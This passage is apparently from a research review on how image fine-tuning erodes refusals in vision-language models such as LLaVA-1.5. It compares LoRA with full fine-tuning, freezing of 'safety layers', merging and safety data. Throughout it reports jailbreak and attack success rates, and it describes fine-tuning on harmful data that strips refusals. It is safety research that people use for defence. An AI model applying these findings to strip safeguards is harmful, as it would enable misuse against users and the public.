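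Because string matching misclassifies some responses, Zong and colleagues scored the answers again with Llama Guard. On plain AdvBench requests, the 7B rates were 2.50% for Vicuna, 6.92% after full fine-tuning and 12.40% after LoRA, in the same order as with string matching but with a slightly wider gap. On unsafe XSTest prompts, the rates were much lower than with string matching (1.5%, 11.0% and 15.0%), but the order was again the same. For the 13B model, the XSTest rate was 1.0% for both Vicuna and the fully fine-tuned model, and 6.0% after LoRA.

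The classifier also makes errors. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, which also studies LLaVA-1.5, reports an ASR on MM-SafetyBench of 96.37% by string matching and 33.92% by Llama Guard 3. In that study, the classifier caught illegal activity and hate speech but missed topics such as financial advice and health consultation. For Zong and colleagues' comparison, the two measures' agreement on the direction of the difference matters more than the ASR either one gives.

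LoRA's disadvantage does not extend to FigStep's printed requests. By Llama Guard's scoring, the attack success rate for the 7B model was 88.8% after full fine-tuning and 83.5% after LoRA. For the 13B model, the rates were 88.1% and 87.2%. Nearly every attack succeeded, so FigStep is a poor measure of small differences in refusal, but these results don't support a general claim that LoRA is less safe on images.

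### How large the gaps are compared with sampling error

Another set of harmful prompts would have given somewhat different rates. If the two models' answers were independent, the standard error of the gap between them would be

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two attack success rates and n is the number of prompts. For XSTest n is 200. Zong and colleagues give 500 for AdvBench, but most of their percentages are only possible with 520, so the intervals below use 520. Each cell shows how many percentage points LoRA's rate is above that of full fine-tuning, with a 95% interval.

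| Test | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, plain | 4.2 (0.8 to 7.6) | 2.3 (0.2 to 4.5) |
| AdvBench, with suffix | 4.0 (−0.8 to 8.9) | 8.5 (3.5 to 13.4) |
| XSTest, unsafe | 4.5 (−4.4 to 13.4) | 4.5 (−1.9 to 10.9) |

The XSTest gaps between LoRA and full fine-tuning do not clearly exceed sampling error. At 7B the difference is nine prompts, 62 answered instead of 53. The 13B gap on AdvBench with the suffix does exceed sampling error, and so do the gaps on plain AdvBench, though only narrowly at 13B. The safety loss from full fine-tuning itself is easier to establish. On XSTest, the fully fine-tuned 7B model's rate was 17 points above Vicuna's, with an interval of about 10 to 24.

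These intervals are probably too wide, because both models answered the same prompts and are likely to fail on many of the same ones. McNemar's paired test uses only the prompts on which the two models differ, but Zong and colleagues don't report how many there were. For the 7B XSTest result, a net difference of nine would be significant at the 5% level if the models differed on 17 prompts or fewer, but not if they differed on more. With 17, the LoRA model alone would have answered 13 and the fully fine-tuned model alone would have answered four.

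Neither calculation covers variation between training runs, which is a bigger problem. Each cell is based on one model per scope, and two LoRA runs with the data in a different order might differ by a few points. The direction is consistent across the two sizes, which helps, but the three tests at each size use the same pair of models, so they are not independent. The result is moderately good evidence that these LoRA checkpoints are less safe on text than their fully fine-tuned counterparts, and weaker evidence about LoRA in general.

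### The flagged training samples

Zong and colleagues attribute the difference to unsafe examples in LLaVA's training set. Llama Guard flagged 247 samples, including sexual role play, abuse aimed at a religion, references to drugs and several kinds of jailbreak, and they expect that it missed others. They argue that LoRA learns more effectively than full fine-tuning from a small dataset, so it may learn these few unsafe examples more readily and overwrite more of the backbone's earlier safety training.

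The flagged samples are under 0.04% of the 665,000 in the set, but some training batches have a higher concentration of them. According to Liu, each batch of 128 contains either only image conversations or only text conversations. The roughly 40,000 text conversations from ShareGPT would fill about 310 of the 5,200 batches. If all the flagged samples were text, those batches would contain an average of 0.8 each. Some involve images, so the true average is lower.

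To test their explanation, Zong and colleagues removed the flagged samples and retrained the 7B and 13B models with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Removing the samples lowered the rate more for LoRA than for full fine-tuning on all three harmful tests at both sizes, as their explanation predicts. On plain AdvBench, the 7B rate fell from 10.62% to 5.96% with LoRA and from 6.45% to 5.77% with full fine-tuning, leaving a difference of one request out of 520 (about 31 versus 30). On XSTest at 13B, however, LoRA's rate was still 4.0 points higher than that of full fine-tuning, compared with 4.5 before.

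Removing the harmful samples did not restore refusal to the backbone's level. On XSTest, the 7B models still answered 22.5% (full fine-tuning) and 21.5% (LoRA) of unsafe prompts, compared with Vicuna's 9.5%. Cleaning the data reversed 4 points of the 17-point increase under full fine-tuning and 9.5 points of the 21.5-point increase under LoRA. Llama Guard may have missed enough harmful samples to explain the rest, but it seems more likely that ordinary image questions and answers also weaken refusal, since they train the model to always answer.

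LLaVA's developers trained the models on the original data, whereas Zong and colleagues trained the models on cleaned data and do not report retraining on the original data in the same way. Part of the change could therefore come from differences in software or ordinary variation between runs. Zong and colleagues' Llama Guard scores suggest that this is a real concern. On plain AdvBench, the fully fine-tuned 7B model's rate by this measure rose after cleaning, from 6.92% to 9.42%, while the LoRA model's fell from 12.40% to 8.80%. The two rates still end up close together, but partly because full fine-tuning got worse, which removing harmful data should not cause.

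Vicuna, the backbone, was also trained on ShareGPT conversations, which complicates the explanation further. It may already have seen some of the flagged text and still have refused most unsafe prompts. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh et al., 2024) notes that Vicuna's developers first removed inappropriate content with OpenAI's moderation tool, which makes it less likely that Vicuna had seen the flagged text.

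If LoRA learns more readily from a few examples, it should also learn refusal more readily from a small safety dataset. Zong and colleagues built such a dataset, VLGuard, with 2,000 images and about 3,000 questions and answers, many of them refusals. When they mixed it into LLaVA's training data, the 7B model's ASR on plain AdvBench fell to 0.19% under both scopes, and its XSTest rate fell to 4.0% under both. With the suffix, full fine-tuning had slightly lower rates than LoRA, 10.58% against 11.15% at 7B and 8.46% against 11.15% at 13B. LoRA's lack of advantage here counts somewhat against their explanation, although 3,000 fairly uniform examples may be enough for either scope to learn from. For developers, adding a little safety data to the mix made the choice of scope nearly irrelevant on these tests.

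### Ten times the learning rate

The standard LLaVA-1.5 recipe trains LoRA at ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning (0.0002 against 0.00002). *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* lists the same two rates and describes its settings as meant to match the official ones. The paper keeps the projector at 0.00002 during LoRA training, so only the adapters use the higher rate. Jiao (2025) also used 0.0002 to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5-7B, but a copy of an earlier LLaVA LoRA script on Hugging Face, written for a dataset of 80,000 samples, uses 0.00002.

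Zong and colleagues used the official models for their main comparison, so LoRA almost certainly had the tenfold higher learning rate. They say they used the official hyperparameters for the runs that mixed in VLGuard, and they presumably did the same for the runs on cleaned data. They therefore compared two complete recipes, and the result can't separate the effect of restricting the update to low rank from the effect of the higher learning rate.

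A tenfold rate does not mean that LoRA moves the backbone ten times as far, because the rate applies to A and B and not to W itself. A rough calculation for the first update gives a sense of scale. AdamW, the optimiser in the LLaVA recipe, initially changes each trainable number by about the learning rate, η. Under full fine-tuning, each entry of W thus moves by about η. Under LoRA, A receives no gradient at first because B is zero, so only B moves. Each entry of W then changes by α/r times a sum of r terms, each an entry of A multiplied by plus or minus η. The typical size is

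(α/r) · √r · σ · η

where σ is the spread (standard deviation) of A's random starting values. Common LoRA software sets σ to about 0.009 for a matrix of width 4,096. With the official r = 128 and α = 256, the typical change comes to about 0.2η. At equal learning rates, LoRA's first step would move W about a fifth as far as full fine-tuning's first step. At ten times the rate, it moves W about twice as far. The ratio will change as training goes on and A begins to move too, so this is no estimate of the final distance. It does show that the official LoRA recipe need not be the gentler one, despite training far fewer numbers. Both sets of weights are public, so researchers could measure W′ − W directly.

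In Zong and colleagues' results, LLaVA's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, fell about as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. The 7B model lost 11.0 points with LoRA and 12.0 with full fine-tuning, and the 13B model lost 11.0 and 9.8. This also suggests that LoRA did not change these models much less than full fine-tuning did, since a much smaller change would be expected to preserve more of the score. Biderman and colleagues, by contrast, found that models trained on code and mathematics forgot less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

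The cleaned-data runs are evidence against the simplest learning-rate explanation of the safety gap, that LoRA was less safe only because larger steps carried it further from Vicuna. If that were true, LoRA should have stayed less safe after cleaning, since almost all of the training data was unchanged. The gap mostly closed instead, which suggests that LoRA's result depended particularly on the flagged samples. But a higher learning rate could be what made those samples matter, because each rare example then changes the model more before other examples can counteract it. Zong and colleagues could therefore be right about the harmful data but wrong that LoRA made the model sensitive to it.

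Separating the two would require repeated training runs for each scope at several learning rates, and comparing models that are equally skilled on images. Using equal learning rates wouldn't be enough, since the same rate changes W differently under LoRA and full fine-tuning.

### Later work on the two scopes

There may be no direct replication of Zong and colleagues' comparison. Later papers mostly vary something else, or state a general view without a matched pair of runs to support it. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs (2025)* notes in its review of earlier work that safety falls after both full and LoRA fine-tuning of text models. Its own experiments use LoRA to add refusals to reasoning models, a task it distinguishes from fine-tuning a model that is already safe. These experiments don't show whether LoRA would preserve Vicuna's refusals while the model learns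 to handle images.

Contrary to Zong and colleagues' finding, *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models (2025)* states that more safety is lost when training changes a larger portion of the parameters, because extensive updates disrupt the original alignment. The survey cites an earlier work for this and does not itself compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents (2026)* found more misalignment at higher LoRA ranks, but it used deliberately harmful training data and included no fully fine-tuned model. LoRA could become less safe as its rank rises and still be less safe than full fine-tuning under a recipe like LLaVA's.

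### Released models with different scopes

Another approach is to take released models whose developers trained different sets of parameters and compare each with its own language-model backbone. Zong and colleagues included one such model, MiniGPT-v2, whose developers trained Llama-2-Chat 7B with LoRA. Llama-2-Chat answered none of the plain AdvBench requests, while MiniGPT-v2 answered 19.04%. The share of unsafe XSTest prompts answered rose from 3.0% to 16.5%, and the share of safe ones rose from 68.4% to 88.8%.

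MiniGPT-v2's rise on AdvBench is more than twice the 7.34-point rise for LLaVA-7B with LoRA, even though its backbone had stronger safety training. MiniGPT-v2 has no fully fine-tuned version for comparison, so this result can't be counted as further evidence against LoRA. The model also differs from LLaVA in its backbone, connector and training data, which included instructions written by a language model, and any of these could explain the size of the loss. The prompts may have differed as well, because Zong and colleagues used each model's default system prompt where it had one. The ranking of the two models also depends on the test. With the suffix added, MiniGPT-v2 answered 22.5% of the AdvBench requests, far below the 82.31% for LLaVA-7B with LoRA. MiniGPT-v2's RLHF-trained backbone seems to have kept much of its resistance to that jailbreak, while LLaVA's backbone, Vicuna, lacked that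 resistance even before multimodal training.

In 2024, Pantazopoulos and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5 13B with Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B. They used 40 harmful questions, five on each of eight prohibited subjects, and four jailbreak prompts from an existing dataset. Combining every question with every jailbreak prompt gave 160 more queries. The vision-language models received each query twice, once with a relevant photograph from LLaVA's training data and once with a blank white image. The researchers labelled all 1,800 responses by hand as refusals, neutral, harmful or not applicable. Their agreement on a subset of 100 responses was moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.674, where 1 is perfect agreement).

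In all three pairs, the vision-language model gave harmful answers more often than its backbone. LLaVA's rate of harmful answers was 27.5 percentage points higher than Vicuna's with a jailbreak and 6 points higher without one. The other two pairs showed the same pattern, with lower rates of harmful answers. Without a jailbreak, the relevant photograph led to more harmful answers than the blank image, but with one it led to fewer. Hand labelling avoids the worst errors of string matching and classifiers, though 40 questions is a small sample for the condition without a jailbreak.

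This supports the broader claim that multimodal training makes models easier to misuse, but it provides little evidence about the scope of the effect. The blank image was meant to imitate pure text, but it still passes through the encoder and projector and adds vectors to the backbone's input. Pantazopoulos and colleagues therefore measured the text difference and the image difference together. They also acknowledge that they did not test removing the image completely.

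The pairs also differ in more than one part of the training. All three began with a stage that trained only the connection between image and text. LLaVA's developers kept the vision encoder frozen throughout. The other two teams trained theirs in later stages, though Qwen-VL-Chat's was frozen again at the end. Zong and colleagues list the backbones of LLaVA and Qwen-VL as fully fine-tuned, and that of the first InternLM-XComposer as trained with LoRA. Pantazopoulos and colleagues tested its successor, but do not specify in their description which backbone weights changed.

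That omission matters because InternLM-XComposer2 uses an unusual form of LoRA whose low-rank matrices act only on image tokens. The layer computes Wx plus the low-rank addition for an image vector x, but only Wx for a text vector. If training left W frozen, the model would answer a text-only prompt exactly as its backbone does, however high the rank. If its developers also updated W during instruction tuning, its answers could differ from the backbone's. The test could not distinguish these cases because every prompt to the vision-language model contained an image, so the adapters were always active.

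Zong and colleagues also tested ten released models on the VLGuard test set, where every prompt includes an image. For five of these models, the table shows the share of harmful requests about harmless images that the model answered and the share of harmful images that it failed to refuse.

| Model | What multimodal instruction tuning changed in the backbone | Harmful request, harmless image (%) | Harmful image (%) |
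|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | Nothing (connector only) | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | LoRA | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| InternLM-XComposer | LoRA | 61.8 | 44.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | All weights | 87.5 | 72.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | All weights | 88.0 | 42.4 |

InstructBLIP, the model with the frozen backbone, did worst, and the two LoRA models' results are far apart. InstructBLIP also started from an older version of Vicuna and was trained on different data, so its poor result may not be due to freezing the backbone. The backbone may have already answered many of these requests before an encoder was attached.

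## Llama-2-Chat adapted to images with different layers frozen

Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of which parameters are trained. Lee and colleagues kept the backbone, data and training recipe fixed and varied only which backbone layers were frozen. Freezing nine middle layers preserved some refusals on text, while freezing 17 later layers did not.

### Refusals during training

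They used Llama-2-Chat 7B as the backbone and followed the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, with full fine-tuning in stage 2. Before training, they removed every sample whose question or answer Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe, and every image that an explicit-content detector flagged. This filtering will have missed some harmful examples, which Zong and colleagues blamed for LoRA's results, but they should matter much less here.

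Average text-only ASR rose from 10.4% for the parent to 54.4% for the adapted model. The average combines SorryBench, where ASR rose from 6.5% to 26.2%, and WildJailbreak, where it rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. These figures imply that WildJailbreak carries about 88% of the weight, so the average mostly reflects resistance to jailbreak prompts.

Lee and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 400 steps and tested each one. Text-only ASR rose as training went on. This tells us less about the effect of changing the weights, because the weights don't change by the same amount at each step. The learning rate climbed during the first 3% of training and then fell along a cosine curve, so the first half of the steps accounts for about 80% of the summed learning rate. Later copies had also seen more questions, nearly all of them followed by an answer, so we can't separate the effect of larger weight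 changes from the effect of more examples that rewarded answering.

The models probably also received more training than in the standard recipe. The batch size was 64 samples, compared with 128 for LLaVA-1.5, and the learning rate was the same (0.00002), so stage 2 had up to 10,400 steps instead of about 5,200.

On prompts with images, the adapted model's average ASR was 96.2%, with at least 96% on each of the three benchmarks. The parent model has no image score for comparison. The average also may not measure harmful content, so it would be unwise to read it as the share of answers that would help someone do harm. Lee and colleagues name Llama Guard 3 as their judge, but *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* reports that LLaVA-1.5 scored 33.92% with Llama Guard 3 and 96.37% with string matching, and their own MM-SafetyBench result of 96.4% is close to the string-matching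 score. This does not prove a mistake, because the models differ and the two teams may have shown the classifier different parts of the exchange.

### General ability after adaptation

The same training barely changed general language ability. The average score on seven text benchmarks was 51.4% both before and after adaptation. The largest gain was 2.9 points, on the trivia test TriviaQA, and the largest loss was 2.0 points, on the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard. The score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 17.8% to 16.3%.

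The loss of safety was therefore not due to a general decline in the backbone's abilities, and a developer who checked only the usual benchmarks would have missed it. Lee and colleagues also suggest that learning to process images improves reasoning in general, but gains of one to three points in three of the tests are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

Zong and colleagues, however, found that LLaVA-1.5 7B lost 12.0 points on MMLU after full fine-tuning. Both findings may be right, because that model has Vicuna as its backbone and Lee and colleagues did not use MMLU. Their seven benchmarks also don't test whether a model follows detailed instructions, one of the abilities that joint training damaged in Iskandar and colleagues' 3D models. The finding that general ability held therefore covers only average performance across knowledge, commonsense reasoning, mathematics and multilingual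 understanding.

### Hidden states in the original and adapted models

To look for the cause inside the model, Lee and colleagues gave the same harmful text questions to the original Llama-2-Chat and to copies from early, middle and late in the adaptation. At each layer they took the hidden state, the vector that the layer passes on, at the last position of the sequence. They then computed the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors:

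cos(hₗ, h′ₗ) = hₗ · h′ₗ / (‖hₗ‖ ‖h′ₗ‖)

where hₗ comes from layer l of the original and h′ₗ from layer l of the adapted model. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The similarity was close to 1 in the first layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and about 0.2 in deeper ones. It fell gradually over training, but layers 6 to 14 already had fairly low values at the early stage.

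Although the paper's abstract calls this an analysis of "internal model weights", the comparison is between activations. The difference matters because each layer works on what the layer before it produced. In simplified form,

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ; θₗ)

where θₗ stands for the weights of layer l and fₗ for what the layer computes with them. Suppose that training changes only layer 3. Every later layer then receives a different input and will usually produce a different output, even though its own weights are exactly what they were. Differences can build up with depth in this way, so a similarity of 0.2 near the top doesn't show that training changed the top layers most.

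Lee and colleagues compared weights in one place, to confirm that freezing had worked. In the model with layers 6 to 14 frozen, the weights of those layers had a cosine similarity of 1.0 with the original model's. The hidden states in these layers could still have shifted, because training had changed the earlier layers, 0 to 5.

Low similarity in deep layers may also be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. The model's next token is computed from the last position, so if the original is about to begin a refusal and the adapted model is about to begin an answer, their vectors near the output should differ whatever happened in the lower layers. A second comparison in the same paper fits this reading. Lee and colleagues trained the adapted model further, once on more multimodal chat and once on VLGuard's safety data, and compared each version with the adapted model they started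 from. On harmful questions, the chat version's hidden states stayed consistently similar, while the safety-trained version's similarity fell to nearly 0.7 in the higher layers. They conclude that safety training and image training change the model in divergent directions. But only the safety-trained version had switched from answering such questions to refusing them, which would separate the vectors on its own.

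The analysis also lacks a comparison on harmless questions. If similarity falls just as far on those, the 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 reflects general drift and isn't specific to safety.

### How Li and colleagues located the safety layers

The interest in layers 6 to 14 comes from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024). In four safety-trained text models, the researchers compared hidden states for pairs of normal questions and for pairs of one normal and one malicious question. In the first layers, the two kinds of pair were about equally similar. From a middle layer onward, the mixed pairs diverged faster, which suggests that the model had begun to treat malicious questions differently. Three pretrained models without safety training showed no such gap.

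This gave a rough range, which they refined by multiplying the weights of a block of layers by a constant and counting refusals on 721 harmless questions containing alarming verbs. They measured over-refusal because the models already refused nearly all truly harmful questions, which left little room for change. Llama-2-Chat normally refused 169 of the 721. With layers 9 to 14 scaled by 1.15, it refused 237. Extending the block down to layer 6 raised the count to 297, but including layer 5 as well cut it to 189. Adding layers above 14 also lowered the count. They named layers 6 to 14 the safety layers.

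The proposed defence, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), freezes this block and trains the rest of the model. The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model did not refuse after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless conversations.

| Model and its safety layers | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Earlier layers frozen | Later layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
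| Llama-2-7b-chat (6–14) | 1.35 | 10.58 | 2.88 | 33.65 | 13.65 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (6–12) | 5.77 | 44.42 | 9.62 | 59.42 | 37.31 |
| gemma-2b-it (6–11) | 3.27 | 18.27 | 5.58 | 19.42 | 19.81 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct (11–15) | 0.77 | 40.00 | 7.12 | 34.04 | 35.12 |

In all four models, freezing the safety layers preserved far more refusals than freezing the layers before or after them. The difference is most striking in Phi-3-mini because only five of its 32 layers are safety layers, while the later block has 16. In both Llama models, freezing the earliest layers left the model clearly less safe than freezing nothing.

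### Freezing different layers during image training

Lee and colleagues applied the same method to image training. They froze one block of Llama-2-Chat's layers and fine-tuned the others on the usual data. The second column gives the share of backbone weights that were trainable, calculated from the layer dimensions. The remaining columns give Lee and colleagues' results. Multimodal helpfulness is accuracy on image benchmarks.

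| Frozen layers | Trainable share of the backbone | Text-only ASR | Multimodal ASR | Safe questions refused | Multimodal helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 58.6 | 97.3 | 25.1 | 64.3 |
| 0–5 (6 layers) | 82% | 65.3 | 98.4 | 21.3 | 65.1 |
| 6–14 (9 layers) | 73% | 41.3 | 91.5 | 27.4 | 65.2 |
| 15–31 (17 layers) | 49% | 61.6 | 97.9 | 26.1 | 48.3 |

Within this backbone, safety loss does not simply follow the number of trainable parameters, contrary to the rule stated in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*. By that rule, the last row should have the lowest ASR because training could change only half the backbone, but it has the second highest. Freezing roughly half as many layers as in that row, in the middle of the backbone, gave the only clear improvement.

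A general reluctance to answer also doesn't explain the middle block's advantage. The model with that block frozen refused 27.4% of safe questions, against 25.1% with nothing frozen, a difference of about six questions out of 250, while its ASR was 17.3 points lower. It learned its image tasks as well as the fully trained model did. Freezing layers 15 to 31 lowered helpfulness by 16 points without improving safety. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model could not learn high-level image representations with those layers fixed.

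Most of the safety loss remained with layers 6 to 14 frozen. Text-only ASR still rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, so freezing prevented only about 36% of the increase, measured against the table's baseline. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on harmless text, freezing prevented about 83% of the increase. Their fine-tuning set was hundreds of times smaller, and they tested with plain harmful requests, which are easier to refuse than jailbreaks. Either difference could explain the gap.

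One possible reason freezing the earliest layers does harm is that the remaining layers, including the safety layers, have to change more to learn the same task. Lee and colleagues don't report how far each layer's weights moved, so their experiment can't confirm this. They could have checked using the saved models.

### A baseline that does not match

The paper gives two sets of figures for Llama-2-Chat adapted with nothing frozen. In the main results, text-only ASR is 54.4%, multimodal ASR is 96.2% and refusal of safe questions is 19.6%. In the freezing table, the same configuration has 58.6%, 97.3% and 25.1%. These are within 0.2 points of the paper's results for an adapted Vicuna, which are 58.7%, 97.3% and 25.3%. But the helpfulness score of 64.3 matches Llama-2-Chat's, not Vicuna's 61.1. Someone may have copied Vicuna's safety figures into the wrong table, or the row may come from a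 second training run whose safety results were close to Vicuna's by chance.

With a baseline of 54.4% instead of 58.6%, the benefit of freezing layers 6 to 14 falls from 17.3 to 13.1 points, and the rates for the other two frozen blocks are 10.9 and 7.2 points above the baseline instead of 6.7 and 3.0. Only freezing the middle block helps with either baseline. This conclusion doesn't really need the baseline, since the middle block's 41.3% is at least 20 points below the rates for the other two blocks, provided that all three rows are correct.

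The mismatch between the baselines matters more for claims about small differences. If the two baselines are separate runs of one recipe, repeating a run can shift ASR by about four points. The 3.0-point rise from freezing layers 15 to 31 would be within that range, so we could say only that freezing them failed to help, not that it made the model less safe. Lee and colleagues report one result per configuration and no intervals.

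They also froze layers while adapting Vicuna v1.5. Text-only ASR was 11.6% for the parent, 58.7% after ordinary adaptation and 47.6% with the freeze. The freeze also lowered multimodal ASR from 97.3% to 93.7% and helpfulness from 61.1 to 60.0. Freezing reduced the loss of safety, as it did for Llama-2-Chat, but it prevented only about a quarter of the rise in text-only ASR. They didn't adapt Vicuna with other layers frozen, so this part of the experiment doesn't test whether the position of the frozen layers matters. Li and colleagues had not located Vicuna's safety layers, and its sensitive block might begin or end elsewhere.

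All four of the Vicuna baseline's scores are identical to those the paper lists for the released LLaVA-1.5 7B. If this unfrozen baseline is the released model, its developers trained it on unfiltered data with larger batches, and the 11-point difference includes the effects of the data and batch size as well as the freeze.

Vicuna's refusal rate on safe questions barely changed during ordinary adaptation, from 27.3% to 25.3%. On these figures, the model lost its ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones, which is worse than becoming more compliant overall. Using string matching, Zong and colleagues found a much larger drop in refusals of safe questions, from 26.0% for Vicuna to 8.8% for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The two teams' results are close for Vicuna but differ by about 16 points for the adapted model. It will remain unclear how much of the loss is specific to harmful requests until someone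 resolves this difference by rescoring the same answers.

### Why the freeze did little for images

Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered multimodal ASR by only 5.8 points, to 91.5%. Lee and colleagues attribute the small drop to the parent model's safety training, which was on text and so left little to preserve for images. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) provides more direct evidence from classifiers trained on a model's text activations to separate safe from unsafe instructions. In the middle layers, their accuracy dropped by about 30 points, to roughly 60%, when the instructions came with images. The classifiers labelled about 70% of unsafe image instructions as safe.

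If that also holds for Llama-2-Chat, freezing the middle layers preserves a mechanism that misclassifies most harmful requests when an image is present. Freezing can then protect refusals of text requests without fixing the failure on requests with images. D'Incà and colleagues found that Gemma 3's image activations already lean towards refusal, so this may not apply to every model.

Adding safety data, unlike freezing layers, reduced multimodal ASR more than text-only ASR. When Lee and colleagues mixed VLGuard into the image training and froze nothing, Llama-2-Chat's multimodal ASR dropped to 3.1%, but its text-only ASR only fell from 54.4% to 44.8%. Vicuna's multimodal ASR was 8.0% and its text-only ASR was 51.1%. A developer might want to combine the two methods, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

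Merging two finished models lowered both rates much further. One was the safety-trained version and the other the chat version, and each weight of the merged model is a weighted average of theirs:

θ = αθ_safe + (1 − α)θ_chat

With α = 0.4, the merged Llama model had a text-only ASR of 0.31%, a multimodal ASR of 0.72% and a helpfulness score of 61.6. Every backbone weight had been trainable in both of the models that were merged, yet the merged model gave fewer unsafe answers than the original Llama-2-Chat. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety depends only on how much the backbone changes. Merging worked less well for Vicuna, whose helpfulness fell to 49.4.

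### Later evidence from multimodal models

No later study appears to have repeated the layer-freezing experiment in image training. Work from 2026 examines where safety-related activity occurs in multimodal models, but it provides only modest evidence that this activity is mainly in the middle layers.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides the most favourable evidence that safety depends on particular layers. Its defence suppresses activations linked to unsafe answers, and the researchers applied it at different depths. In LLaVA-OneVision, the mean attack success rate (ASR) was 21.7% when they intervened in layers 16 to 24, 26.8% in the early layers and 23.8% in the late ones. In Qwen2.5-VL, the rates were 11.5% for layers 10 to 18, 12.1% for early layers and 13.8% for late ones. The best layers matched those identified by a separate causal analysis.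 But their advantage over the next-best region was 2.1 points in one model and 0.6 in the other, so the effect varied gradually with depth and had no sharply bounded site.

Other studies link refusals to activity in more parts of the model. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) found that the hidden states for refused prompts moved towards a refusal direction mainly in the deeper layers. Their separation from the hidden states for answered prompts was strong in Qwen3-VL, intermediate in LLaVA-v1.6 and weak in Phi-3-Vision, so layers that matter in one model may matter little in another. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that changing activations in early vision layers of Qwen3-VL-4B could increase or decrease refusals, with a similar pattern in InternVL2.5-4B. Those layers process the image before the backbone receives it, so freezing part of the backbone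 would not stop them from changing if the developer also trains the vision encoder.

All three studies examine activations in finished models. They can show where an intervention affects refusal, but not which weights a developer should freeze during training.

### The dispute over safety layers in text models

The strongest challenge to freezing comes from a different team working on text models, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They agree that refusal can be located. After fine-tuning on harmful examples had removed a model's refusals, they replaced the hidden state at one layer with the original model's. Refusals came back when that layer was past a certain depth, which was reproducible. But when they froze every layer up to that depth and fine-tuned again with 100 harmful examples, refusal still fell to nearly zero in all six models tested.

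They also froze the blocks of layers that Li and colleagues had published, including layers 6 to 14 of Llama-2-7b-chat. That model refused at least 99% of harmful requests before multimodal training and at most 10% afterwards. Freezing these layers preserved refusals no better than freezing the same number elsewhere.

Their data included harmful examples, whereas the image data in the 2024 experiment had passed a safety filter, so their result doesn't contradict the freezing table. It does suggest that freezing protects less as the share of harmful data grows. When only 5% of the training examples were harmful, freezing kept refusal at 74 to 92% in Llama-3.1-8B, but at 15% most of the protection was gone. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests. With the safety layers of Llama-2-Chat frozen, its harmful rate was 7.9% when they added one harmful sample for every 20 normal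 ones, and 68.3% when they added one for every five. Freezing seems to protect against accidental or mild damage, and image training on filtered data is closer to that case than to a deliberate attack.

When Lee, Lee and colleagues froze the layers that training had first relied on, the damage moved to layers that were still trainable. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring hidden states had brought refusals back at layer 15, but after the freeze it did so at layers 27 and 28. As they froze more of the model, the total weight update fell to 0.55 times its unrestricted size, while the average change in each matrix that was still trainable rose to 1.57 times its former size. The smaller total change to the backbone did just as much harm to refusal. This shift to other layers could explain why most of the text-only safety loss remained in Llama-2-Chat when layers 6 to 14 were frozen, since changes in the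 other 23 layers may have weakened refusal in a different way.

In their comparison of scoring methods, Llama Guard rated fewer answers unsafe when the six models had their own measured layers frozen, even though explicit refusals had not returned. Answers that contained no refusal but were rated safe rose from 7% to 30%, and about two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. The 2024 image experiment also used Llama Guard to measure text-only ASR, so part of its 17-point improvement may reflect milder answers rather than preserved refusals.

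Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, doubt that safety has a separate location in a model's weights. They extracted the main directions of the weight changes that safety training had made in five Llama and Qwen models. They then fine-tuned the models and kept only the part of each update along these directions. Compared with keeping an equally large random part, this made training on mathematics improve mathematical skill more and training on harmful data do more harm. When they trained on a mix of harmful and useful data and removed these directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning.

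Llama-2-Chat's score on general benchmarks stayed at 51.4%. If safety and general ability were thoroughly entangled, such a large fall in refusal would probably have reduced knowledge or reasoning too. The findings are compatible if image training changes weights that serve both purposes, but its data reinforce general ability and never refusal. Freezing whole layers could help even if no direction is used only for safety, because refusal may depend more on those layers than image learning does.

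*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) partly supports the idea that the damage is layer-specific. The method starts from a fine-tuned text model and merges a layer with its counterpart from a safety-trained model only if a cosine-similarity test shows that the layer has deviated from safe behaviour. In four models, this reduced harmful outputs with little or no loss of task performance. Because the test selects layers after training, separately for each model, the method doesn't have to assume that the next round of training will damage a block identified in advance, such as layers 6 to 14.

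## Harmless fine-tuning of audio language models

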